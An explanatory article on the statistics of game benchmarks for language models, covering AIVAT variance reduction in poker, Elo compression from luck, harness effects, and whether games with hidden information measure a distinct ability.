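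Grading each decision against a solver keeps the luck of later cards out of the score. If the solver recommends a call, the call earns full marks whether or not the player would have won. For this reason, *PokerBench* presents its solved situations as a quick and reliable test. With 11,000 situations, a score has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

This precise score doesn't measure winnings, because counting correct answers treats a mistake that loses a tenth of a big blind the same as one that loses fifty big blinds. A tester can fix this by subtracting the expected value of the model's action from that of the best action, but the solver still calculates those values for an assumed opponent. Playing extra hands against an opponent as weak as Llama may therefore be scored as a mistake and still make money.

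### How AIVAT works

AIVAT, from the paper by Burch and colleagues, adjusts the result of the match actually played for luck. Kuhn poker shows the basic idea. In the equilibrium where the first player always checks first (α = 0), that player loses an average of 1 chip with a jack, loses 1/3 with a queen and wins 7/6 with a king. The average over the three cards is a loss of 1/18 of a chip.

The adjustment for a card is the average value before the deal minus the value of the card dealt. For a king it is −1/18 − 7/6, or −1.22 chips, so a player who wins 2 chips with a king gets an adjusted score of 0.78. A player with a jack always loses 1 chip in this equilibrium, and the adjustment of +17/18 brings the score to exactly −1/18.

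The same adjustment works for any random event whose probabilities are known, including a player's choice to bluff. If both players follow this equilibrium and the tester knows the exact value of every position, the first player's results become much less variable:

| Adjusted for | Standard deviation (chips per hand) | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.18 | 100% |
| First player's card | 0.75 | 41% |
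| Both cards | 0.47 | 16% |
| Both cards and second player's choices | 0.38 | 11% |
| Both cards and both players' choices | 0 | one hand |

Adjusting for the cards still leaves luck in the score, because good poker players randomize their choices. An unlucky player might bluff only when the opponent happens to call. Earlier methods such as MIVAT adjusted for chance events like the deal. AIVAT also adjusts for the choices of any player whose strategy is known.

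For a finished hand z, the full estimate is:

AIVAT(z) = Σ π(z′)v(z′) / Σ π(z′) + Σ k(z)

The first part replaces the actual payoff with an average. It considers every hand z′ that the known player could have held, given the same betting, shared cards and opponent's cards. Each payoff v(z′) has a weight π(z′), the probability that the deal and the known player's strategy would lead there. The second part adds one adjustment, k, for each random event and each choice by the known player. Leaving aside the averaging over possible hands, each adjustment is:

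k = Σ p(a)u(a) − u(o)

Here p(a) is the probability of outcome a, u(a) is its estimated value, and o is the outcome that occurred.

The adjustments don't bias the score because they average to zero. Each adjustment is Σ p(a)u(a) − u(o), and since outcome o occurs with probability p(o), the average of u(o) is also Σ p(a)u(a). This holds even if the estimates u are poor. Wrongly valuing a jack above a king would make the adjusted scores vary more, but they would still have the right average over many hands.

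The first part is also unbiased. The opponent cannot see the known player's cards, so they would have acted with the same probability in every hand z′, and that unknown probability cancels out. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by adapting its play to the estimator. The proof requires exact probabilities and value estimates fixed before the hand.

When a language model plays a poker program, the program can supply the probability of each action it might take. When two language models play each other, usually neither strategy is known, so the tester can adjust the score only for the cards. In tests by Burch and colleagues, adjusting only for the cards cut the standard deviation by 18 per cent, so about a third fewer hands were needed for the same precision. Knowing one player's strategy as well cut it by 69 per cent.

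### Why the reported gains differ

The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the same gain looks larger when reported as a reduction in variance. Burch and colleagues reduced the standard deviation from 26.0 to 8.1 chips, a factor of 3.2. This cuts the variance about tenfold, and the hands needed to detect an edge of 5 bb/100 fall from 260,000 to about 25,000. Provost and colleagues quote the same threefold and tenfold gains for GTO Wizard's benchmark. An 82 per cent cut in the standard deviation would reduce variance about thirtyfold.

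In a later version of the AIVAT paper, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) report that the method cut the standard deviation by 85 per cent in a match between a program and human professionals, so 44 times fewer hands were needed to reach the same statistical conclusion. The formula had not changed, but the value estimates were probably better. The 2017 estimates came from a much smaller version of Hold'em in which most cards were indistinguishable.

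The amount of noise in the score also depends on the players. With two equilibrium players in Leduc Hold'em, the value estimates were nearly perfect, and knowing one player's strategy reduced the standard deviation by 99.8 per cent. When the opponent instead called or raised at random, the same estimates fitted the game less well and the reduction was 75 per cent. Language models also differ in how noisy their results are. In GTO Wizard's benchmark, GPT-4's margin of error was almost six times Gemini 3.1 Pro's after the same 5,000 hands, so GPT-4 would need roughly thirty times as many hands for equal precision.

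Two matches in 2016 and 2017 show the practical benefit of AIVAT. DeepStack's developers used it and got statistically significant results against individual professionals after each had played for a few hours. The Libratus match used simpler adjustments and took nearly three weeks of full-day play to establish a result against its four opponents combined.

### What poker costs to measure

Game Arena had no such reference program for its poker matches and relied on playing many hands. Poker made up 20.4 per cent of the matches across its ten games but 72.5 per cent of the spending, about $1.04 million out of $1.44 million. Each match had 100 hands and needed an average of 258 calls to each model. The average match cost about $35, compared with $8 for a game of chess.

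Poker also needs more matches. Plomecka and colleagues allowed each pair of models up to 200 poker matches and 40 chess games, stopping early once it was clear which model ranked higher. On average, a pair played 79 poker matches and 12 chess games. Without early stopping, poker would have cost about $2.68 million.

At Game Arena's average price of 35 cents a hand, 260,000 hands between two models would cost about $90,000. Matches against a reference program are cheaper mainly because AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed. In GTO Wizard's benchmark, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost 38 cents a hand, or $1,915 for 5,000 hands, and took 636 hours of running time.

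Having models write poker programs also saves money, because the programs can play without further calls to the model. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues entered such programs in six-player tournaments and averaged the results of several trials. This method tests programming as well as poker, and a model may write a program that plays better than the model itself does.

### Why luck compresses Elo ratings

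Luck also affects ratings that a tester has measured precisely. Elo ratings count only who won, not by how much, and in a short poker match the better player often loses. Suppose one player has a true edge of 16 bb/100 and the winner is whoever has more chips at the end. If match totals follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 13 big blinds a hand, the rating difference depends heavily on the length of the match:

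| Hands per match | Better player wins | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 34 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 109 |
| 10,000 | 89% | 365 |

The skill gap between the players is the same in all three rows. Playing more 100-hand matches would make the 34-point figure more precise but would not move it closer to 365.

This may help explain why Game Arena's poker ratings span only 439 points, while its chess ratings span 1,648. Other possible reasons are that the models are more alike at poker and that 11 of the 39 models in the chess ranking have no poker rating. Still, a 50-point gap in poker can represent a larger difference in play than a 50-point gap in chess. The top poker rating is uncertain by about 20 points and the top chess rating by about 40, but the poker margin is nearly twice as large relative to the range of ratings in each game.

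### Noise without dice or cards

Scores in deterministic games are noisy too, because randomness in a model's wording can lead it to solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail it on the next. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong result is at most 0.5, so by the same sample-size formula, about 384 puzzles are enough to measure a success rate to within 5 percentage points. Berdoz and colleagues tested each puzzle type with only five puzzles, and a score of four out of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent.

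In an earlier Game Arena chess tournament, 18 models each played 680 games. The top two finished 6.7 Elo points apart, with a 95 per cent interval from −62 to +67, so it was unclear which of them was stronger.

The starting player can also have an advantage. In Four in a Row, the first player can always win with perfect play, so the result of a single game between two perfect players would depend only on who started. In Dark Hex, the first player won 61.6 per cent of 2,424 games between models. Having each pair of players play in both orders balances out this advantage.

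The harness adds errors that do not average out. When a model makes an illegal move or runs out of time or tokens, the harness may ask again, choose a legal move for the model or count the game as lost. In PokerSkill, Li and colleagues' software took the most conservative available action when a reply was invalid, which happened in fewer than 0.1 per cent of hands. A stricter rule would matter more for a model that often gives invalid replies.

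Game Arena retested eight models after updating its harness. Their overall ratings rose by 21 to 101 points, with the largest gain for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the same period, the ratings of 15 models that kept their old setup moved by at most 27 points. Claude Opus 4.6's original rating had a margin of error of only about 10 points because it covered luck in the games but not the effect of the harness.

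## Do the two kinds of game measure different abilities?

In 2024, Duan and colleagues reported that language models failed at deterministic games but were competitive in games with chance or hidden information. This pattern would be good evidence that the two kinds of game measure different abilities if it were general, but much of it may come from how the test worked.

Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 played 50 matches of each of GTBench's ten games. In most games the opponent was Monte Carlo tree search, a program that plays out many possible continuations (here 1,000) and picks the move that tends to do best. A model's score was its points minus the opponent's, divided by their combined points. A score of −1 means the model lost every match, and 0 means the players were equal.

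In the four games with neither chance nor hidden information (tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Nim and Breakthrough, a race between two rows of pawns), every model scored −1. In five of the other six, including Kuhn poker and Pig, scores were close to 0. The models had some idea of how to play the board games, since they clearly beat an opponent that moved at random.

### Opponents, luck and small games

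The search program was a much harder opponent in the four deterministic games, which Duan and colleagues note are small enough for it to play almost perfectly. It does not have this advantage when it cannot see the cards or predict the dice.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent was a rule called tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Whatever the other player does, the two totals can differ by at most the gap in points that one betrayal creates. Almost any player would therefore score near 0, so such a score is very weak evidence about ability.

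Luck also narrowed the scores, and counting wins instead of chips made this worse. Suppose each match of Kuhn poker is a single hand. A player who acts first and always bets wins 61 per cent of hands against an equilibrium opponent, because the opponent often folds. GTBench's measure would give this strategy a score of +0.22, even though it loses an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand, twice as much as a perfect player would lose.

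Liar's Dice does not fit the pattern. Players bid on dice they can only partly see, yet the models scored close to −1. Duan and colleagues explain that the two-player version has so little randomness that it resembles a game of complete information. They may be right, but the game's class still did not predict the result.

When the opponent was another language model, GPT-3.5, the difference between the classes was much smaller:

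| Model | Four deterministic games | Six other games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.07 | 0.11 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.10 | −0.17 |

With 50 matches per game, the gap between a model's two averages has a standard error of roughly 0.09. GPT-4's gap of 0.06 could easily be noise. DeepSeek's gap of 0.27, which is in the opposite direction, probably is not. These scores also cannot show whether models in general are worse at one class of game. If GPT-3.5 and its opponents were equally bad at Connect Four, they would all score 0.

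The order of Llama 3 and CodeLlama also depended on the choice of games. Leaving out Breakthrough, which is larger than the other deterministic games, lowered Llama 3's overall average from 0.04 to −0.01 and raised CodeLlama's from −0.01 to 0.08.

### Later results by class

BotzoneBench, by Li and colleagues, shows how far models have come since. In tic-tac-toe, all five of its leading models managed draws against a perfect program, and Gemini 3 Pro drew every game. In the other seven games, they reached these levels against Botzone's ladders of programs:

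| Model | Gomoku | Ataxx | Reversi | Chess | Hold'em | Landlord | Mahjong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A level means something different in each game, so only the order of models within a column is informative. The main pattern is that one model, Gemini 3 Pro, leads in every column except chess. Size also helped in both classes of game. The smallest Qwen3 model stayed at level 0, the level of random play, in three of the five board games and two of the three card games.

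There are some signs of specialization. GPT-5.2 reached the highest level in chess but tied for the lowest in Texas Hold'em. Li and colleagues found that it bet all its chips in 2.5 per cent of its poker decisions, five times as often as Gemini 3 Pro. This looks like a tendency specific to poker, and GPT-5.2 did about as well as most of the other models in the remaining card games.

The ladders are uneven. Li and colleagues had trouble finding strong poker programs, and Gemini 3 Pro beat the best one available. Their chess programs had large gaps in strength between levels. The poker levels are probably far apart too, because each match lasts only 20 hands. Given the standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand used earlier, a program would need an edge of about 150 big blinds per hundred hands to win 70 per cent of such matches.

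PuzzlePlex has results for stochastic puzzles only when models write programs to play them. The table averages the two difficulty levels reported by Long and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Player | One player, deterministic | One player, stochastic | Two players, deterministic | Two players, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
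| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Hand-written programs | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The models scored higher on stochastic puzzles with one player and on deterministic puzzles with two. A difference in ability between the two classes would probably not reverse with the number of players, and the scoring offers a simpler explanation. In MaxTarget, a one-player stochastic puzzle, the player draws coins from bags, so any working program collects something. Some other one-player puzzles give 1 for success and 0 for failure. In two-player puzzles, the score is the share of matches won, which luck pulls towards 0.5.

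### Ten games on one system

Game Arena allows a better comparison because its models play one another on the same platform. By November 2026, 39 models had played 147,015 matches. This table, from the results of Plomecka and colleagues, shows the gap between the highest and lowest rating in each game:

| Game | Anything hidden? | Highest-rated model | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | no | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 |
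| Checkers | no | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,375 |
| Lines of Action | no | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,274 |
| Four in a Row | no | Gemini 4 Carbon | 995 |
| Dots and Boxes | no | Claude Fable 5.2 | 907 |
| Word Association | yes | Gemini 4 Carbon | 706 |
| Dark Hex | yes | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 544 |
| Coin Game | yes | GPT-5.5 | 514 |
| Poker | yes | GPT-6 Astra | 439 |
| Bargaining | yes | Gemini 4 Carbon | 317 |

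In Lines of Action, each player tries to gather all their pieces into one connected group. Word Association resembles the party game Codenames, where one teammate gives clues to help the other find secret words. In the Coin Game, two teammates collect coins without being able to talk to each other. (The Dots and Boxes ranks given earlier alongside chess and checkers are in fact the ranks for Four in a Row. Gemini 4 Carbon comes last at Dots and Boxes.)

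The gap between the best and worst models is wider in every game where players see everything than in any game where something is hidden. The best chess model should beat the worst almost every time, but the best bargaining model should score only about 86 per cent against the worst. As in the 2024 finding, weaker models do less badly when something is hidden.

Luck compresses the poker ratings, as the previous section explained. Dark Hex has no dice or cards, but players have to guess where their opponent's tokens are, and they can guess well by luck. It also lasts only about 8.5 turns per player, compared with 42 in chess, so a better player has fewer chances to build an advantage. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because Four in a Row takes only 11.5 turns and its ratings have a range of 995.

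A wide range means that better models win more reliably. Whether the games measure different abilities depends on whether the same models are better at each game, which the range does not show.

### Do the same models do well?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is identical, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If d is the difference between a model's ranks in two games and n is the number of models, the correlation is:

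ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For chess and Dark Hex, the squared differences in rank add up to 726 across 28 models, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.80. Compression does not affect this measure much, because it shrinks the gaps between ratings without changing their order.

We calculated the correlations below from the published ratings. They cover only the 28 models with a poker rating, which excludes some of the newest, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

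| Game | Average with the (other) fully visible games | With Dark Hex | With poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Checkers | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Four in a Row | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Dots and Boxes | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Lines of Action | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Dark Hex | 0.69 | – | 0.26 |
| Bargaining | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Poker | 0.41 | 0.26 | – |

Results on Dark Hex, poker and bargaining correlate no better with one another than with results on the board games, which is evidence against hidden information calling for an ability of its own. Dark Hex has an average correlation of 0.69 with the fully visible games, about the same as those games have with each other (0.67). Chess correlates more strongly with Dark Hex than with any of the four fully visible games.

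Poker has an average correlation of only 0.41 with the fully visible games. Hidden information alone probably doesn't explain this, because poker correlates even less with Dark Hex, which also has hidden information. Poker also involves chance, betting and bluffing, and its low planning rating is another difference.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for much of the gap because they are good at most of the board games but have the two lowest poker ratings. Without them, poker's average correlation with the fully visible games rises to 0.57, and its correlation with Dark Hex to 0.45. Their weakness at poker may be real, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also did worse than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time in GTO Wizard's benchmark, which used different software and a different opponent.

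The correlations are imprecise because there are so few models. A measured correlation of 0.26 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6, and 0.80 with one from about 0.6 to 0.9. The uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest, because models from the same developer tend to have similar strengths. For example, six of the top eight chess models in this group are Gemini models, and the bottom four are Claude models. The high correlation between chess and Dark Hex may partly reflect how Google and Anthropic train their models.

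### Two models with nearly equal ratings

Plomecka and colleagues compare two models that had almost the same overall rating when they first published their ranking. Claude Opus 5 stood at 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 243. Their matches against each other went very differently from game to game:

| Game | Claude Opus 5 wins | Draws | GPT-5.6 Sol wins | Reasoning tokens per turn (Opus / Sol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
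| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5,089 / 1,741 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 | 11,968 / 5,731 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 | 11,752 / 4,195 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 | 19,707 / 11,547 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4,802 / 4,361 |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 | 3,553 / 1,180 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 | 2,591 / 855 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 | 844 / 1,819 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 | 968 / 2,043 |

Claude Opus 5 seems better at deterministic games and GPT-5.6 Sol at games with hidden information, except that the reverse was true in chess and Dark Hex. GPT-5.6 Sol won all eight chess games, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time between equal players. Its poker result is also unlikely to be luck. The bargaining and Dark Hex results are weaker evidence, since equal players would fairly often finish that far apart.

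Another possible explanation is that each model does better at the games on which it writes more reasoning (last column). On the four board games that Claude Opus 5 won, it wrote between 1.7 and 2.9 times as much reasoning as its opponent. In poker and bargaining it wrote less than half as much, and in chess the two wrote about the same amount. If this explanation is right, a change in settings might remove the difference. However, writing more did not always lead to a win, since Claude Opus 5 wrote three times as much in the Coin Game and only broke even.

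The two models also play poker in different styles. In 2,000 hands, Claude Opus 5 bet or raised in 49.6 per cent of its actions and GPT-5.6 Sol in 29.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5 may have lost because it bet too often, so its loss does not necessarily mean that it is generally bad at reasoning about hidden information.

### What a skill profile adds

Plomecka and colleagues turn such results into skill profiles. They multiply a model's margin in each game by the experts' rating of how much the game demands a skill, and average over the games. Suppose a model has a margin of +0.1 in chess and −0.1 in poker. Using the experts' ratings given earlier for chess and poker, the model's scores are:

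planning: (0.1 × 4.93 − 0.1 × 2.93) / 2 = 0.10

uncertainty: (0.1 × 0.47 − 0.1 × 4.93) / 2 = −0.22

The profile describes the model as good at planning and bad with uncertainty, but a model that understood uncertainty perfectly and had learned a bad habit of calling too many bets would get the same profile. The poker result also lowers the planning score, even if planning had nothing to do with the losses. Six skill scores calculated from ten game results cannot provide more evidence than the results themselves.

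A profile can also hide a serious weakness. Gemini 4 Carbon scores at or near the top on all six skills but comes last at Dots and Boxes, which the experts rated as demanding in planning, tactics and spatial reasoning.

### Other differences between the games

Gemini 4 Carbon's last place at Dots and Boxes is hard to explain as a lack of ability, because it comes first at the other four fully visible games. It used an average of 46,326 tokens per turn there, more than twice as many as any other model. Plomecka and colleagues give no reason for the result, but the model may have run out of time or tokens. If it did, the rankings make a technical failure look like a strange gap in its reasoning.

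Changing the harness can also change how models rank, even when the models themselves stay the same. Game Arena retested eight of 23 models with an updated harness. Across all 23, the correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.87, and one model moved eight places. Among the 15 models that were not retested, the correlation is 0.99.

The way a benchmark treats illegal moves can favour one class of game. When models played PuzzlePlex's puzzles move by move, rule violations ended about a fifth of the games played by DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini and nearly a third of those played by GPT-4.1. All of these puzzles were deterministic, so illegal moves could only make models look worse at deterministic games. In further tests on two of the puzzles, Long and colleagues found that giving models a list of legal moves consistently helped. BotzoneBench provides such a list in every game, and even the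 smallest model it tested followed the rules.

Familiarity probably explains some of the differences between chess and checkers. It could also raise or lower the correlation between two games, whether or not they require the same reasoning.

The benchmarks also test different models. GTBench's finding comes from models of 2023 and 2024 that wrote at most 1,024 tokens per answer, so it may reflect an inability to search within that limit. Even within Game Arena, the poker results stop in early October 2026, while results for the other nine games run to 11 November.

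### Changing one property at a time

A cleaner test would compare two versions of one game that differ in a single property. Hex and Dark Hex would suit this test because they have the same board, moves and aim, but Dark Hex hides the opponent's tokens. Game Arena includes only Dark Hex, so its results cannot show how much hiding the tokens affects a model's play.

In Hex, a player can often connect two tokens through either of two empty cells. In the ordinary game, the player can safely leave the gap open and play elsewhere, because if the opponent takes one cell, the player sees it and takes the other. In Dark Hex, the player can't see the opponent's moves, so the gap is safe for one turn but not for two, since by then the opponent may have taken both cells. The player has to decide whether closing the gap is worth a move, which depends on how likely the opponent is to attack there.

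Adding a coin toss before each turn to decide who moves would test chance as well, and give all four combinations:

| | Players alternate turns | Coin toss decides who moves |
|---|---|---|
| **All tokens visible** | Hex | Hex with chance |
| **Opponent's tokens hidden** | Dark Hex | Dark Hex with chance |

The tester should keep the board size, notation, token limit and handling of illegal moves the same in all four versions. The software should also list the moves a player may try, without revealing the opponent's tokens. A further version of Dark Hex could show the player a record of every cell they have tried and what happened. If this record helps a model much more in Dark Hex than in ordinary Hex, the model was probably losing track of its earlier attempts and their results. If the record doesn't help, the model more likely has trouble guessing where the unseen tokens are.

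Choosing opponents takes more care, because a program that plays Hex perfectly may be poor at Dark Hex, which would repeat GTBench's problem. Plomecka and colleagues cite approximate equilibrium strategies for Dark Hex on a 4 by 3 board, where an ordinary program can also solve Hex exactly. On such a board, a tester could measure how much each move worsens a model's expected result against strong play instead of counting wins. A board this small might be too easy for the best models, so the tester would also need matches between models on larger boards.

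The tester should also run each version twice, because noise alone keeps correlations below 1. Suppose two runs of Hex correlate at 0.9, and so do two runs of Dark Hex. If Hex and Dark Hex also correlate at 0.9, hiding the tokens has not changed which models do well, even if all of them play worse. If they correlate at 0.5, the two versions must reward partly different abilities.

The same approach works for other games. A tester could show backgammon players all the dice rolls in advance, which removes the chance but leaves the board and moves unchanged. In Texas Hold'em, dealing the players' cards face up would leave only the shared cards uncertain. A model that plays well with face-up cards but badly with hidden ones can calculate odds, so the problem must be what it infers from its opponents' bets or what its own bets reveal.

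### When models write code

A model that is allowed to write a program no longer has to track the board or do arithmetic itself. A program can search thousands of positions, count mine layouts and choose at random with exact probabilities. If models perform differently on the two kinds of game mainly because they make mistakes in these tasks, letting them write code should remove most of the difference.

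PuzzlePlex's results do not settle this, because many of the programs did not work. Only 61 per cent of the runs of o4-mini's programs ended normally, and in 26 per cent the code did not meet the stated requirements. More than half of the runs of QwQ-32B's programs failed with a syntax error. The best of a model's 32 programs is a better guide to what it can do. At the normal level, o4-mini scored:

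| Type of puzzle | Average program | Best program | Hand-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player, deterministic | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| One player, stochastic | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Two players, deterministic | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Two players, stochastic | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The best model-written programs beat the hand-written ones in one deterministic and one stochastic category, so neither kind of puzzle is consistently harder for models that write code. The comparison depends partly on the quality of the hand-written programs, for which Long and colleagues used exhaustive search where it was fast enough and simpler methods elsewhere. Choosing the best of 32 after seeing the scores also overstates the model's ability.

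Letting a model write code to play a game changes which abilities the game tests. To play well, the model has to program a good search for Hex, a correct count of possible mine layouts for Minesweeper, and something like counterfactual regret minimization for poker. Someone who knows these methods can program all three, so general knowledge of algorithms may matter more than any special talent for deduction or handling risk.

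One difference is likely to remain, because errors in deduction are easier to find than errors in probability. The Minesweeper program in *AutoHarness*, for example, uses a faulty formula to estimate risk. A poor estimate only makes the program lose somewhat more often, which is hard to notice in a game where even perfect players sometimes lose. If its deductions were wrong, it would soon open a mine in a cell it had marked as safe, and a test would expose the fault. A model that improves its code by trial and error may therefore fix its deductions long before its probabilities.

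*Husky Hold'em Benchmark* also has models write programs, but only for poker, so it has no deterministic game to compare against. Asking the same models to write programs for both Hex and Dark Hex, with equal time to test them, would show whether the probabilistic version takes longer to get right.
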